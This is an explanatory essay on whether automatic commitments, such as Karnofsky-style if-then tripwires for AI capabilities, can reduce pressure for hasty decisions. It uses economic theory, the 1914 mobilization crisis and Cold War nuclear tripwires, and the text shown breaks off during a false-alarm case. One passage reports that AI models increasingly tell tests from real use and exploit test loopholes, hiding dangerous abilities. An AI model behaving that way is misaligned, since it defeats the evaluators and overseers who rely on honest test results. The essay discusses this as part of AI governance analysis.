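# Can Automatic Commitments Reduce Pressure for Hasty Decisions in AI Development?

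## What an automatic commitment is, and how it could ease or add to pressure

An automatic commitment is a response that a person or institution fixes in advance for when a stated condition occurs, leaving little or nothing to decide at the time. A company that trains artificial intelligence (AI) models might promise to stop training any model that a particular test shows to be dangerous. Armies, central banks and stock exchanges made such commitments long before AI companies did. Supporters think they spare decision-makers from choosing under pressure and in doubt. Critics reply that a commitment fails if the people who made it picked the wrong condition, and that the pressure may move to whoever decides whether the condition has occurred.

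### Triggers, responses and ways out

The trigger is the measured condition that sets off the response, such as a test score, a price, or a number of computing operations. The response is whatever then has to happen, such as a halt in training or a closed market. Many commitments also have an override, which lets some person or body stop or change the response. Some have an escape clause, a written condition under which the committed party may set the commitment aside. An override depends on someone's judgment, so other people can pressure that person to use it. An escape clause works more like another trigger, and someone also has to measure whether its condition has been met.

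A trigger can fire when the danger is absent, which is a false alarm, or fail to fire when the danger is present, which is a missed trigger. A more general weakness is brittleness, which means that a commitment tends to work until conditions differ from those its drafters foresaw, and then does harm or collapses.

Commitments vary in how much choice they leave. Discretion, which means deciding case by case, leaves the most. *Rules vs. Discretion* (Buol and Vaughan, 2003), an article for the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, uses disaster relief as an example. A government with full discretion sets its relief policy anew after each flood. A government under a rule might have to pay every victim up to 10 percent of the damaged property's pre-flood value, regardless of location, or it might never be allowed to pay anything. Published formulas that officials consult but may depart from, such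 as the Taylor rule for interest rates, fall between discretion and a binding rule. Machines that act alone leave the least choice. *An Essay on Bargaining*, by the economist Thomas Schelling (1956), mentions the time lock on a bank vault. A robber gains nothing by threatening the manager, who cannot open it early.

Making a commitment more automatic leaves fewer points at which pressure could change the decision, but also fewer at which someone could notice that the trigger has fired by mistake. Keeping a human override is the obvious remedy, but it may help less in practice than it seems to. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls human overrides of AI systems' decisions essential in some safety-critical uses, but adds that they are limited because people tend to defer to machines and are slow to decide.

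### Why AI developers decide in haste

An AI company has to decide repeatedly whether to keep training a model, whether to let its own staff use it and when to sell it. Rival models of similar ability tend to appear within months of one another, so a company that delays even briefly can lose its lead. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a study of strains in AI governance, describes how, when one laboratory weakens its safety standards, the others face market incentives to follow, because rivals that spend less on safety can undercut them. Launch dates add to the pressure, because once a company has told customers and investors when a product will arrive, it is harder to act on a worrying test result in the last week.

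*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources who think the gap between AI's power and human control is widening dangerously fast. Staff also accuse management of putting the race ahead of safety, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful* (The New Voice of Ukraine, 2026), a summary of the same reporting. These accusations come from one side and don't establish how many decisions haste changed. Managers do sometimes wait despite this pressure. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company held back its Mythos model for four months, according to *“I take responsibility”: Amodei defends Anthropic's race to the top* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI cancelled a release altogether, according to a headline in the Otago Daily Times, *OpenAI scraps release of new model over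 safety concerns* (2026). People outside the companies can't tell how many other delays the pressure prevented.

The tests make matters worse because they seldom give a clear answer. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies released models with extra safeguards after their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Models have also become more likely to tell a test from real use and to exploit loopholes in the test, so testers could miss a dangerous ability. The same report describes an "evidence dilemma" in which acting early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed. A manager who reads "we could not rule it out" a few days before a launch can honestly argue for either course, and pressure probably has the most influence in that position.

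### The case for binding oneself

Schelling gave the best-known account of how a person can gain by giving up choices. In his example, a buyer values a house at $20,000 but wants to pay no more than $16,000. The seller knows how much the buyer values the house, so the seller won't believe him if he just says he won't go higher. At $17,000, he would still come out $3,000 ahead. Suppose the buyer then makes an enforceable bet with a third party, and will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Paying $17,000 would now leave him $2,000 behind, so he really would refuse, and a seller who knows about the bet can only accept his offer or lose the sale.

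*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a paper on how the United States could reassure its adversaries if AI gave it a decisive advantage, calls a commitment credible when adversaries believe its maker will uphold it. The paper separates measures that change the downsides of an action from measures that remove the option of taking it. Schelling's bet is the first kind, and the time lock is the second.

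Some of Schelling's other examples come closer to the idea of relieving pressure. *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960, reissued 1980) gives the example of the secret ballot. Threatening voters is pointless if they cannot prove how they voted, because no punishment could depend on their vote. Schelling interprets an old English law against paying tribute to coastal pirates in the same way. A manager with no power to approve a launch would be similarly protected, at least from people who know the manager lacks that power.

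The same essay contains most of the critics' case. The seller could offer the third party a modest sum to release the buyer from the bet, so that the bet serves, in Schelling's words, "to shift the locus and personnel of the negotiation". In an AI company, the third party's counterpart is the tester or committee that certifies the result. Schelling also expected people who want to retreat to look for a way to reinterpret their promise, and noted that a vague term such as "productivity" makes this easier. If the other side can see such a way out, the threat is weaker. When two parties bind themselves to incompatible positions before either hears from the other, as might happen if they bargain by letter, both are stuck.

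This applies only partly to AI. Schelling's commitments work by changing what somebody else does, and one company's promise to stop may do little to its rivals except let them take the lead. The promise is meant to change the company's own later choice, and the more useful theory for that comes from macroeconomics.

*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) analyzes time inconsistency, in which a plan that was best when made is no longer the planner's preferred choice when the time comes to act. In one example, a government that wants no houses on a flood plain announces that it will build no dams there. People can foresee that once houses stand on the plain, dams will be worth their cost and the government will build them, so they ignore the announcement and fill the plain with houses. A law against building houses there would have prevented this.

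In symbols, let π₁ and π₂ be the government's policies in the two periods, x₁ and x₂ what people do, and S the measure of how well things turn out for society. People's first choice depends on both policies, x₁ = X₁(π₁, π₂), because they look ahead; their second is x₂ = X₂(x₁, π₁, π₂). A government that chooses π₂ only when period two arrives takes x₁ as given and sets

∂S/∂π₂ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂π₂) = 0.

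The best plan, seen from the start, has one more term on the left-hand side:

(∂X₁/∂π₂) × [∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂x₁)].

This term captures how the later policy affected people's earlier choices through their expectation of it. Under discretion, the policymaker leaves it out. The two methods give the same policy only when the term is zero, which happens if people's first choice does not respond to the later policy or if the response does not affect S. The background paper for Kydland and Prescott's Nobel Prize (2004) gives tax rates and monetary policy as areas where the problem arises.

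The argument doesn't assume that the government is hurried or short-sighted. Kydland and Prescott stress that the trouble is "not due to myopia" and would remain even if policymakers knew exactly what their actions would do. So the theory explains why a calm planner might want a rule, but it doesn't by itself explain haste. The link to haste is that a launch date, a signed contract or a reserved block of computing time can play the same part in an AI company as the houses in the flood plain example. If everyone expects the company to release a model whatever the tests show, they will plan for the release, and by the time the results arrive, stopping will cost far more than it needed to. If they had believed a promise to stop, they would have planned differently.

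Strict rules can do harm even here. If a river that almost never floods sweeps away homes, a strict no-relief rule leaves the owners with nothing, even though they ignored no warning. Buol and Vaughan conclude that discretion does better when the environment is uncertain and people believe what officials announce. They add that political independence, or a reputation for following through, can partly substitute for a rule. AI development is extremely uncertain, so it meets the first condition for preferring discretion. But it is doubtful that people would believe the announcements, because the officials making them run companies in a race.

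### Karnofsky's proposal for AI

Holden Karnofsky, then a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute on international affairs, described how such a rule might work for AI in a 2024 primer on if-then commitments. In the standard form, if an AI model has capability X (the tripwire), safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer will delay release or further development until they are.

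Karnofsky's main example concerns weapons of mass destruction, such as chemical and biological weapons. The tripwire is a model's ability to advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance, for instance above 10 percent, of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. He has in mind someone with a college education but no deep expertise, who has perhaps $50,000 and six months. Once a model has this ability, the developer may release it only in ways that prevent even a determined user from using it for that purpose, and may store it only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to steal it. A developer that cannot meet both requirements should neither release the model nor keep it. Karnofsky thinks that in practice this probably means pausing development when the first warning signs appear.

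The proposal is attractive because it is meant to restrict only models with the dangerous ability, so people who expect the danger next year and people who never expect it can sign the same commitment. The doubters would be agreeing to little more than some testing. A commitment also gives engineers a date to work toward. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Karnofsky listed first among his original goals a "forcing function" that would make companies work urgently on safeguards before they needed them. He wrote that the commitment did not have to be ironclad for that purpose, as long as falling short would be embarrassing. The hope is that the pressure will come earlier and do some good then.

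The claim about cost holds only if the tests are accurate. An ideal test would give novices a dangerous model and see whether they could build the weapon, but nobody will run that test. Most companies instead ask the model questions that are much easier than the real task. A poor score is therefore reassuring, but a good score doesn't show that the model could help with the real task. Tests might miss a dangerous ability because the model would have done better with different prompts or additional tools, or they might raise a false alarm because the model had memorized the answers. Karnofsky proposes a buffer, with safeguards due when tests suggest the ability is near. That should reduce missed triggers, but it would also cause more false alarms and impose some of the cost before the danger has arrived.

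Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, proposed six tripwires:

- advising a nonexpert on chemical or biological weapons of mass destruction
- helping a moderately resourced state program to deploy far more damaging weapons of those types
- making professional persuasion dramatically more effective per dollar
- greatly strengthening the cyber operations of a moderately resourced state
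- speeding up the discovery or exploitation of valuable software flaws
- automating AI research, or dramatically accelerating it

Karnofsky wanted each tripwire to rest on a plausible account of the harm and to concern an ability that might emerge fairly soon. The potential damage had to be very large, with either a nontrivial chance of a catastrophe costing over $100 billion or a substantial chance of one costing over $10 billion. The safeguards also had to be difficult, since a company can adopt easy ones at once without an if-then commitment. Finally, testers had to be able to turn the tripwire's description into what he called a limit eval, the hardest test anyone could run in practice. One such test would have the model guide an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as making the weapon. A model that passes might still be safe, but no practical test could show it, so he would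 have the developer act as if the danger were quite possibly real.

He acknowledged that none of this was mature. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency as AI Products* (Karnofsky, 2024), he argued that companies should publish rough commitments early and keep revising them, as they do with products, because a settled science of AI risk could take decades. (He disclosed there that he is married to Anthropic's president and has financial exposure to both Anthropic and OpenAI.) The argument is reasonable, but it is in tension with the case for binding oneself, because a company that expects to rewrite its commitment next year keeps a good deal of discretion.

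The same goes for the escape clause that the Carnegie Endowment primer suggests for early voluntary commitments, which would let a company stop complying if a less careful developer came close to building more capable models. The clause addresses a real worry, that only responsible developers will restrict themselves, but it also frees the company when competition is fiercest. Karnofsky himself did not expect voluntary promises to hold companies back from large commercial opportunities for long, and he looked to outside auditors and eventually to regulation.

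### A worked example

Some invented numbers show what the argument depends on. Suppose a company loses 30 by stopping, counting missed sales, idle staff and ground lost to rivals. Going ahead does an expected harm of 50 if the trigger is right, and still 10 if it is a false alarm. Without a rule, the decision-maker is under pressure and always goes ahead.

A rule that forces a stop then gains 50 − 30 = 20 for each true alarm and loses 30 − 10 = 20 for each false one. If f is the share of alarms that are false, the average gain per alarm is

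20(1 − f) − 20f = 20 − 40f.

The rule gains 12 per alarm when 20 percent of alarms are false, breaks even at 50 percent, and loses 8 per alarm at 70 percent. The break-even point rises with the stakes. If the harm behind a true alarm were 120, the rule would break even at about 82 percent, which is roughly why people who fear catastrophes will accept a crude trigger.

The rule's value depends as much on the assumption about pressure as on the trigger, because all of its advantage comes from preventing bad decisions that pressure would have caused. If five of ten alarms are false, the rule gains nothing overall, while a calm decision-maker who could tell true alarms from false ones would stop only for the five true ones and gain 100. A calm decision-maker who could not tell them apart, but knew how often the trigger was wrong, would still do at least as well as the rule, because she could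 stop every time when fewer than half the alarms were false and go ahead every time otherwise.

Pressure can also affect the testers who judge whether the trigger has been met. If there are again ten alarms, but now eight are true and two false, testers under pressure might fail to report some of the true ones. The company would then go ahead in those cases, just as it would have with no rule.

| True alarms reported, out of 8 | Gain from true alarms | Loss from 2 false alarms | Net gain |
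|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 160 | 40 | 120 |
| 6 | 120 | 40 | 80 |
| 4 | 80 | 40 | 40 |
| 2 | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 40 | −40 |

In the table, the testers still report both false alarms. If they held back true and false alarms at the same rate, the gain would shrink but stay positive. For example, it would be 60 if they reported half of each. The table's harsher case seems possible where real dangers show up as borderline results, which are easy to explain away, and false alarms come from clear but misleading scores, which are hard to hide. Both cases may be too optimistic, since managers might take the absence of an alarm as permission to go faster. Companies know that withheld alarms are a problem. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was the first company framework of the if-then type. When Anthropic rewrote it in February 2026, one reason it gave was an incentive not to declare thresholds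 crossed, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI.

### Five questions for each case

The same questions apply to mobilization plans in 1914, to central banks and stock exchanges, and to the AI policies of 2026.

1. What did the trigger measure, and how well? The share of false alarms decides whether a rule is worth having at all, and many triggers measure something easier to observe than the danger itself.
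2. Did pressure fall, or did it move to the reading of the trigger or to the time before it? Testers may explain results away. Staff who expect a halt may hurry to finish beforehand, or they may prepare safeguards early, as Karnofsky hoped.
3. Could anyone undo the response? If a company can lift a halt after a week of checking, a false alarm costs it much less than 30.
4. Who could override it, and at what cost? An override that costs nothing to use lets the old pressure back in, and without any override a mistaken alarm has to run its course.
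5. Did rivals face the same rule? Suppose that 20 of the 30 that stopping costs is ground lost to competitors. If the competitors had to stop as well, stopping would cost only 10, and the rule would gain 40 on each true alarm and lose nothing on a false one.

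## Mobilization plans in July 1914

In 1914 every large army in continental Europe had a mobilization plan, a schedule for calling up reservists and taking them by train to the frontier. These plans were only partly automatic commitments. A ruler still had to sign the order, usually after hearing that a rival was mobilizing, but after that his officers had very little left to decide. The plans were also commitments to act rather than to hold back, and their value depended on acting before the other side did.

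### How the plans worked

Railways made the mobilization plans possible but also rigid. In *Railways and the mobilisation for war in 1914*, a talk for Britain's National Archives, Derrick quotes the historian Martin van Creveld's figures for rail traffic. At the time of the Franco-Prussian War of 1870, the record was 8 trains a day on a single-track line and 12 on a double one. By 1914 the figures were 40 and 60. The German deployment alone needed 11,000 trains running ten minutes apart, according to Barbara Tuchman's *The Guns of August* (excerpted on the blog Chicago Boyz, 2018). A late change risked sending soldiers to one place and their ammunition to another.

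Germany expected to fight France and Russia at once. Its plan, named after General Alfred von Schlieffen, relied on Russia taking longer than Germany to assemble an army. Germany would leave its eastern border thinly defended, send most of its troops west, defeat France within weeks and then turn on Russia. According to *The Cult of the Offensive* (Van Evera, 1984), the planners assumed that France would attack anyway once Germany was at war with Russia, that France was near enough to defeat quickly, and that Britain could not send enough troops in time. Each day that Germany waited while Russia prepared left less time to defeat France.

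Germany's route west ran through Luxembourg and Belgium. The Belgian fortress of Liège controlled a railway junction that the German army needed, and the Belgians could destroy the junction's tunnels and bridges if they had warning. A German mobilization was bound to prompt a Belgian one, which would strengthen the fortress. So units of Germany's standing army had to attack Liège as soon as the mobilization order went out, long before mobilization was complete. Germany had no plan for mobilizing and then waiting, which is why Van Evera writes that for Germany mobilization meant war. The planners kept the Liège attack so secret that the chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, did not know about it, and the Kaiser may not have known either.

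Generals in other countries also measured delay in days and hours. Joseph Joffre, the French chief of staff, told his cabinet that once Germany had begun mobilizing, each day's delay in calling up reservists would cost France ten to twelve miles of territory. Many officials also believed that a rival could mobilize in secret for a while. The Russian army had missed Austria's secret mobilization in 1912 and was determined not to miss another.

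In July 1914, governments noticed most major secret measures within about 6 to 18 hours and decided how to respond within a day or two. Van Evera estimates that a country could gain at most two to four days by mobilizing first. Not every general thought such a gap mattered. Erich von Falkenhayn, the Prussian war minister, seemed at one point to accept that Germany might mobilize two or three days after Russia, since Germany would still finish sooner.

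### From 28 July to 4 August

Austria-Hungary blamed Serbia for the 28 June assassination of the heir to its throne and sent Serbia an ultimatum on 23 July. Russia, which backed Serbia, began secret preparations short of mobilization on 25 July. The first reports of these preparations reached Berlin early the next day.

On 28 July Austria declared war on Serbia, and Russia announced that it would mobilize the next day against Austria alone. Russian generals then told their civilian superiors that they had no plan for a partial mobilization. Improvising one would disrupt the railway timetables, and the chief of staff said that a general mobilization would then be impossible. The government had to choose between backing down and mobilizing against Germany as well.

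On 29 July Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the German General Staff, sent the chancellor a memorandum that predicted much of what followed. Moltke (1914) wrote in *The Army Intervenes in the Crisis* that if Austria marched into Serbia, it would also face Russia and have to mobilize the rest of its forces. That would make a clash with Russia inevitable and oblige Germany to mobilize in support of its ally. Russia would then mobilize its remaining districts, call itself the victim of a German attack and bring in France. He expected the war to destroy most of European civilization for decades. He also warned that Germany's position was worsening daily as its neighbors prepared.

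Bethmann Hollweg believed Russia was bluffing until he learned of its partial mobilization, as Marc Trachtenberg recounts in the main essay of *New Light on 1914?* (Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2017). He then demanded, at 3 a.m. on 30 July, that Austria accept a negotiated settlement. The same day, however, Moltke urged Austria to mobilize, arguing that every hour of delay made things worse.

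Russia ordered general mobilization at 6 p.m. on 30 July. Its foreign minister, Sergei Sazonov, apparently hoped to keep this quiet, but by the next morning red posters announcing the call-up of reservists were up in the streets of St. Petersburg. According to Van Evera, rumors reached Berlin late on 30 July, more definite reports at about 7 a.m. on 31 July, and reliable confirmation at 11:45 a.m. Germany ordered preliminary measures at 1 p.m., an hour and a quarter later. That night it gave Russia twelve hours to stop its preparations against Germany and Austria and sent France an ultimatum too.

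On 31 July, the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, was ready to support any reasonable German proposal. If France and Russia rejected it, he would tell them that Britain would have nothing more to do with the consequences. Berlin had probably heard of the Russian mobilization before Grey drafted his telegram about this offer.

Russia did not comply with the ultimatum. On 1 August Germany declared war on Russia, and the Kaiser, Wilhelm II, signed an order that made 2 August the first day of mobilization, as German History in Documents and Images' *The Kaiser's Order for German Mobilization* (1914) records. Then the government misread a message from London as an offer to keep Britain neutral if Germany left France alone. According to HistoryNet, a delighted Kaiser called Moltke back and told him to march the whole army east. Moltke replied that nobody could improvise the deployment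 of millions. The arrangements had taken a year of work, and without them the army would arrive as a disorganized mob with no supplies. "Your uncle would have given me a different answer," the Kaiser said, in Tuchman's account. (The uncle had led Prussia's armies in 1870.)

The Kaiser insisted on holding back the advance into Luxembourg. *Wrong Information*, a brief entry by Historydraft, says that he waited until a telegram from King George V cleared up the mistake, then told Moltke to do as he wanted. Van Evera dates the invasion of Luxembourg to the same day.

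On 2 August Germany asked Belgium to let the German army through and offered to pay for any damage. Belgium refused the next day, and Germany declared war on France. On 4 August German troops marched into Belgium, and Britain declared war on Germany.

### The case that timetables drove the leaders to war

The historian A. J. P. Taylor, author of *War by Time-Table* (1969), wrote that railway timetables had imposed the war on Europe's statesmen. According to Derrick, Taylor reasoned that the mass armies depended on railways, that nobody could improvise a railway plan, and that a country that stopped its plan halfway would see it unravel and lose an opportunity that might not return. Ham, in *War by train timetable*, adds that stopping the trains would have been technically possible but difficult, because one country's departures would set off departures on the other side.

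Van Evera thinks the timetables resulted from a mistake. Before 1914, soldiers and civilians across Europe believed that attackers had the advantage, although machine guns, barbed wire and railways had strengthened defenders. He calls this belief the cult of the offensive. An army that expects to hold its ground can safely mobilize a day late, and its planners can prepare for a war on one frontier only. But if everyone believes that a small lead decides the war, a day's delay looks fatal and improvising looks reckless, so prepared plans have more influence over ministers.

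Van Evera admits that his evidence doesn't entirely support the timetable argument. Germany seems to have decided to attack when it learned of Russia's partial mobilization, before it knew about the general mobilization. If so, a Russian plan for partial mobilization might not have prevented war. He concludes only that the war was "in some modest measure preemptive".

Van Evera also suspects that the generals exaggerated the technical obstacles. Russian officers thought a partial mobilization dangerous, and a finished plan would have made it easier for ministers to order one. He therefore thinks the officers probably chose not to write a plan and later overstated how hard it would be to improvise one. He notes that many observers say German officers also exaggerated when they called a turn to the east impossible. On this reading, the lack of options in late July was partly a policy that officers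 had chosen earlier and then presented to civilians as a technical fact.

Political scientists discuss the general problem under the name "organizational routines", as in Levy's *Organizational Routines and the Causes of War* (1986). A routine is a procedure that an organization has practiced and can carry out without planning it again. An army that has rehearsed only one deployment will offer only that one. Looking back on his later work on the crisis, Levy gives routines and mismanagement a limited role. He concluded that war was already likely at the time of the assassination, given the alliances, the leaders' interests and their troubles at home. The leaders had a little room to maneuver, but it shrank as the days passed.

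### The case that they chose it

In "The Meaning of Mobilization in 1914", an article from the winter of 1990–91, Trachtenberg argued that the leaders were not carried along by events but understood what mobilization would lead to and ordered it anyway. In his 2017 essay, he argues that the Russians could have made their early preparations openly, rather than in secret, if they had thought them harmless. A Russian document from 1912 recommended using clever diplomacy to lull the enemy while preparations went ahead. The head of the Russian army's mobilization section later wrote that the war was already decided after 24 July, though Trachtenberg thinks that is perhaps too extreme. He also notes that blaming military schedules has always had a certain appeal because it relieves politicians of responsibility.

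German officials were making that excuse before the fighting in the west began. On 2 August, London received a report from its ambassador in Berlin that the German foreign secretary had told him all would have been well if Russia had not mobilized against Germany. The report appears in The Lonsdale Battalion's *A Popular History of The Great War*.

Moltke's memorandum is strong evidence for Trachtenberg's view. Moltke listed the steps to a European war two days before Germany took its own first step, so he understood what mobilization meant. But he also wrote as though, barring a miracle, no government could avoid taking its step once another had taken the one before. He may have believed this or just found it useful, since he had been telling colleagues for years that war had better come soon. Lebow (2014), in *What can international relations theory learn from the origins of World War I?*,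 finds that leaders in 1914 tended to exaggerate the constraints on themselves and overestimate the freedom of others.

Some scholars go further than Trachtenberg. Lieber (2007), in *The New History of World War I*, reviews newer historical work and concludes that German leaders provoked the war with "eyes wide open", wanting to dominate the continent and expecting a long and bloody struggle. He denies that they lost control of events or attacked for fear that their enemies would move first. Herwig (2011), in *"Military Doomsday Machine"?*, finds that small groups of men in each capital made deliberate decisions and knew the hazards.

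Lieber's conclusion is hard to reconcile with Bethmann Hollweg's message to Vienna in the early hours of 30 July. It fits better with the account in *The illusion of limited war* (Jarausch, 1969), if one accepts that the chancellor was gambling. In that account, he backed a local war against Serbia knowing that it could become a continental one, and the gamble failed partly because Russia ordered general mobilization. The dispute may never be settled. *The Outbreak of the First World War* (Levy and Vasquez) quotes the historian Paul Kennedy's warning that the war offers enough data to suit any strategist's hypothesis.

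### How going first used up the time

This criticism seriously weakens the claim that timetables caused the war, but not the narrower claim that the plans left less time to decide, which Trachtenberg's own account supports. He largely accepts the argument, which he calls powerful, that Russia's general mobilization cut short negotiations that would normally have produced an agreement. But he adds that governments had begun to take negotiation seriously only because the military measures frightened them. Slower plans might therefore have allowed more time for talks but given governments less reason to hold them.

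Governments also had little time to check what their rivals were doing. A warning from the French ambassador in Berlin convinced Joffre that Germany had been secretly preparing for at least seven days. French and Russian officials exaggerated the German measures and responded with further measures of their own, which alarmed Germany in turn. Another day or two of checking would have used up much of the two to four days a country could hope to gain by moving first. Later plans to launch nuclear missiles on warning of an attack left only minutes for such checks.

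If Lieber is right about Germany, its leaders lost nothing they valued when the talks ended. But the other governments still faced the deadline. Russia moved from partial to general mobilization in about a day, and Grey's best offer came a few hours too late.

Germany's leaders kept some power to halt the mobilization plan. The Kaiser delayed the move into Luxembourg after he had signed the mobilization order, and his generals' advice, rather than any mechanism, kept the army facing west. But a ruler who wanted to overrule the generals had no alternative plan and only a few hours to ask for one. Chancellor Bethmann Hollweg was in a worse position because nobody had told him about the planned attack on Liège, so he could not object to it.

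Fixing a response in advance does not have to create this kind of hurry. Van Evera thinks Germany should have kept the plan of Moltke's uncle, which was to defend in the west and make a limited attack on Russia. That plan would also have used railways and timetables, but it did not depend on taking Liège by surprise, so Germany could have called up its reservists and waited while the diplomats talked.

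## Cold War deterrence: tripwire troops, launch on warning and the Soviet Perimeter system

After 1945, the United States and the Soviet Union prepared responses in advance mainly to prevent a war, whereas the German army's 1914 plan was meant to win one. Each government wanted the other to believe that it would retaliate against an attack even if its leaders were reluctant. The responses also had to work much faster than a mobilization, because a missile can fly halfway around the world in 30 minutes, according to the Reason magazine article *Defense*.

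### Tripwire troops

During the Cold War, as many as 12,000 Western soldiers, about 7,000 of them American, served in West Berlin, deep inside East Germany. They could not have held the city. Schelling asked what so few soldiers could do there and answered, "Bluntly, they can die." He meant that a Soviet attack would kill Americans, and that the United States could not then stay out of the war. Strategists call such a garrison a tripwire force. A treaty alone seemed too weak a commitment, partly because the United States had deliberately left loopholes in its treaties, including each ally's right to decide how much help to send.

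A president still has to order the response to an attack on tripwire troops, so it is not automatic. The troops' presence makes refusing politically painful. This kind of commitment therefore depends on pressure on the president instead of relieving it, in the hope that an adversary who foresees that pressure will never attack.

In *The Truth About Tripwires*, the political scientists Reiter and Poast (2021) doubt that tripwire troops deter attacks. The troops' deaths might not make the public want war. Even if they did, an attacker might expect to win before help could arrive and then fortify its position so well that the defender would give up. In October 1941, attacks on two American destroyers killed 126 men, yet there was no public outcry and President Roosevelt ordered no retaliation. After American peacekeepers died in Beirut in 1983 and Mogadishu in 1993, the United States eventually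 withdrew its forces.

Several researchers have looked for the effect in surveys. Michael Tomz asked Americans about a president who threatened to drive out an invader and then did nothing. They disapproved more strongly if they had read that 20 Americans died in the initial fighting. Musgrave and Ward (2021) tested the effect more directly in *Testing Tripwire Theory Using Survey Experiments*. In their two experiments, attacks on troops stationed abroad raised support for escalation only modestly, and the answers suggested that people wanted revenge more than they worried about the country's reputation. These answers are weak evidence of how people would respond to a real attack, because they would then see the dead on the news and hear the president speak. But other research that Reiter and Poast cite finds that leaders can stir up a desire for revenge or leave it dormant. If so, the response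 depends partly on what the president wants, which a tripwire is supposed to make irrelevant.

Reiter and Poast compare a large American force in South Korea in 1949 with a small one in 1950. In March 1949 the North Korean leader, Kim Il Sung, asked Joseph Stalin to support an invasion of the South. Stalin first asked how many American troops were there. Kim said as many as 20,000, alongside a South Korean army of about 60,000, and Stalin declined. By September the North Koreans put the number of American troops at between 500 and 2,400. Stalin approved the invasion in April 1950, after Kim had assured him it would be over within days. Stalin wanted it finished before the Americans had time "to come to their senses".

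North Korea attacked on 25 June 1950, and the United States went to war after all. The tripwire failed to deter the attack, even though the response it was meant to guarantee did follow. A trigger can also make an attacker hurry if the attacker expects to win before the response takes effect. Stalin was counting on speed, and when he heard of the first American losses he urged Kim to go faster.

Reiter and Poast do not claim that the troop withdrawal alone caused the invasion, and much else changed between the two dates. A rival explanation is that Stalin stopped believing the Americans would fight after Secretary of State Dean Acheson gave a speech in January 1950 that seemed to leave South Korea outside the American defense line. However, Soviet and Chinese officials privately dismissed the speech as a smokescreen. In their remaining case, a counterfactual, Reiter and Poast argue that a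 substantial British force in Belgium would have deterred Germany in 1914 and that a token one would not have, because German generals already expected Britain to fight but to arrive too late.

West Berlin, the standard example of a successful tripwire, may not have tested whether tripwire troops deter an attack. According to Reiter and Poast, archives opened since Schelling wrote contain no sign that Soviet leaders intended to invade the city, even as a contingency.

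Not everyone accepts their conclusion. *Conventional Tripwire Deterrence* (2018), a University of Chicago dissertation, argues that because of nationalism, even a small force commits the defender to respond. Gartzke and Kagotani (2017), in *Being There*, found in data since the Second World War that American forces on an ally's territory strengthened deterrence, while a larger share of forces nearby but outside it was associated with more deterrence failures. But they measured the share of American capabilities in each place, so their results don't settle whether a token garrison is enough.

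### From the sensor to the order

If an enemy could destroy missiles in their fixed silos, a leader might feel forced to launch them before the attack arrived. Launch on warning means firing after sensors report an attack but before any warhead has exploded.

In the United States, warning would come from satellites that detect the heat of missile engines, or from coastal radars that watch for submarine-launched missiles. The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) would tell the president, the only person who could authorize a Minuteman missile launch, according to the National Park Service's *EWO Countdown*. An alarm would then alert the two-person crews in the underground control centers, who would hear the order as a coded message. Detecting the attack, assessing it and sending the order all had to happen in the half hour or less before the warheads landed.

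Launch on warning was an option rather than an automatic commitment, because the president could always decline. Some insiders still thought it dangerous. In 1979 William Odom, a White House national security aide, argued against launching quickly on electronic warnings because he thought the warning systems weren't good enough. His memorandum appears in the National Security Archive's *Launch on Warning Nuclear Strategy and Its Insider Critics* (2019). President Reagan's 1981 directive on nuclear planning kept the option, partly to leave Moscow "uncertain". The ambiguity may have helped deterrence, but a president would have had to decide within a few minutes, without a settled policy to follow.

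The Soviet Union considered launch on warning in the late 1960s and rejected it, according to Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*. It had no radars far enough forward to see missiles early, and it was confident that many of its own would survive an attack. Its procedure had five steps:

1. The early-warning system raises an alarm, graded from a single target to a massive launch, and command centers evaluate it.
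2. The duty officer at the General Staff, the top military command, sets up a conference call among the political and military leaders.
3. If they agree, they send a "preliminary command". In peacetime the equipment physically cannot carry out a launch order, and this command makes it able to.
4. The General Staff waits for confirmation of the attack, normally the detection of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
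5. The leaders may then order a launch, or decide not to.

The procedure separates a step that launches nothing from an irreversible one, and requires much better evidence before the irreversible step. It also gives frightened leaders an alternative to launching at step 3. They could wait because they could retaliate without most of their missiles. Under the assumptions in one Soviet document, only about 15 percent of mobile launchers would survive, but those could still destroy 80 targets in the United States.

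By contrast, Bruce Blair, an American expert on nuclear command, wrote that the Soviets followed the United States into an accident-prone policy of launch on warning (Blair 2014). Part of the disagreement may come from dates and terminology. Podvig agrees that in the early 1980s the Soviet Union began preparing to launch while an attack was still under way, but only after the first explosions. Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces' *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* names a "counterstrike or launch-on-warning strike" as the main Soviet option, but says the decision would come only after a nuclear strike on the country. Since 2020, Russian doctrine has expressly allowed a response to reliable data about a missile launch. Podvig thinks this may be meant to keep attackers uncertain.

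### Four false alarms

On 9 November 1979 the displays at the American missile warning center showed a full-scale Soviet attack on command centers, bombers and land-based missiles. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, notes that the pattern was unmistakable. The cause was a test tape simulating a Russian attack, which someone had fed into a NORAD computer connected to the live warning system. American aircraft took off in response to the warning, according to the online essay *How likely is a failure of nuclear deterrence*. Officers ended the alarm by checking with the radar and satellite stations, which had detected no missiles.

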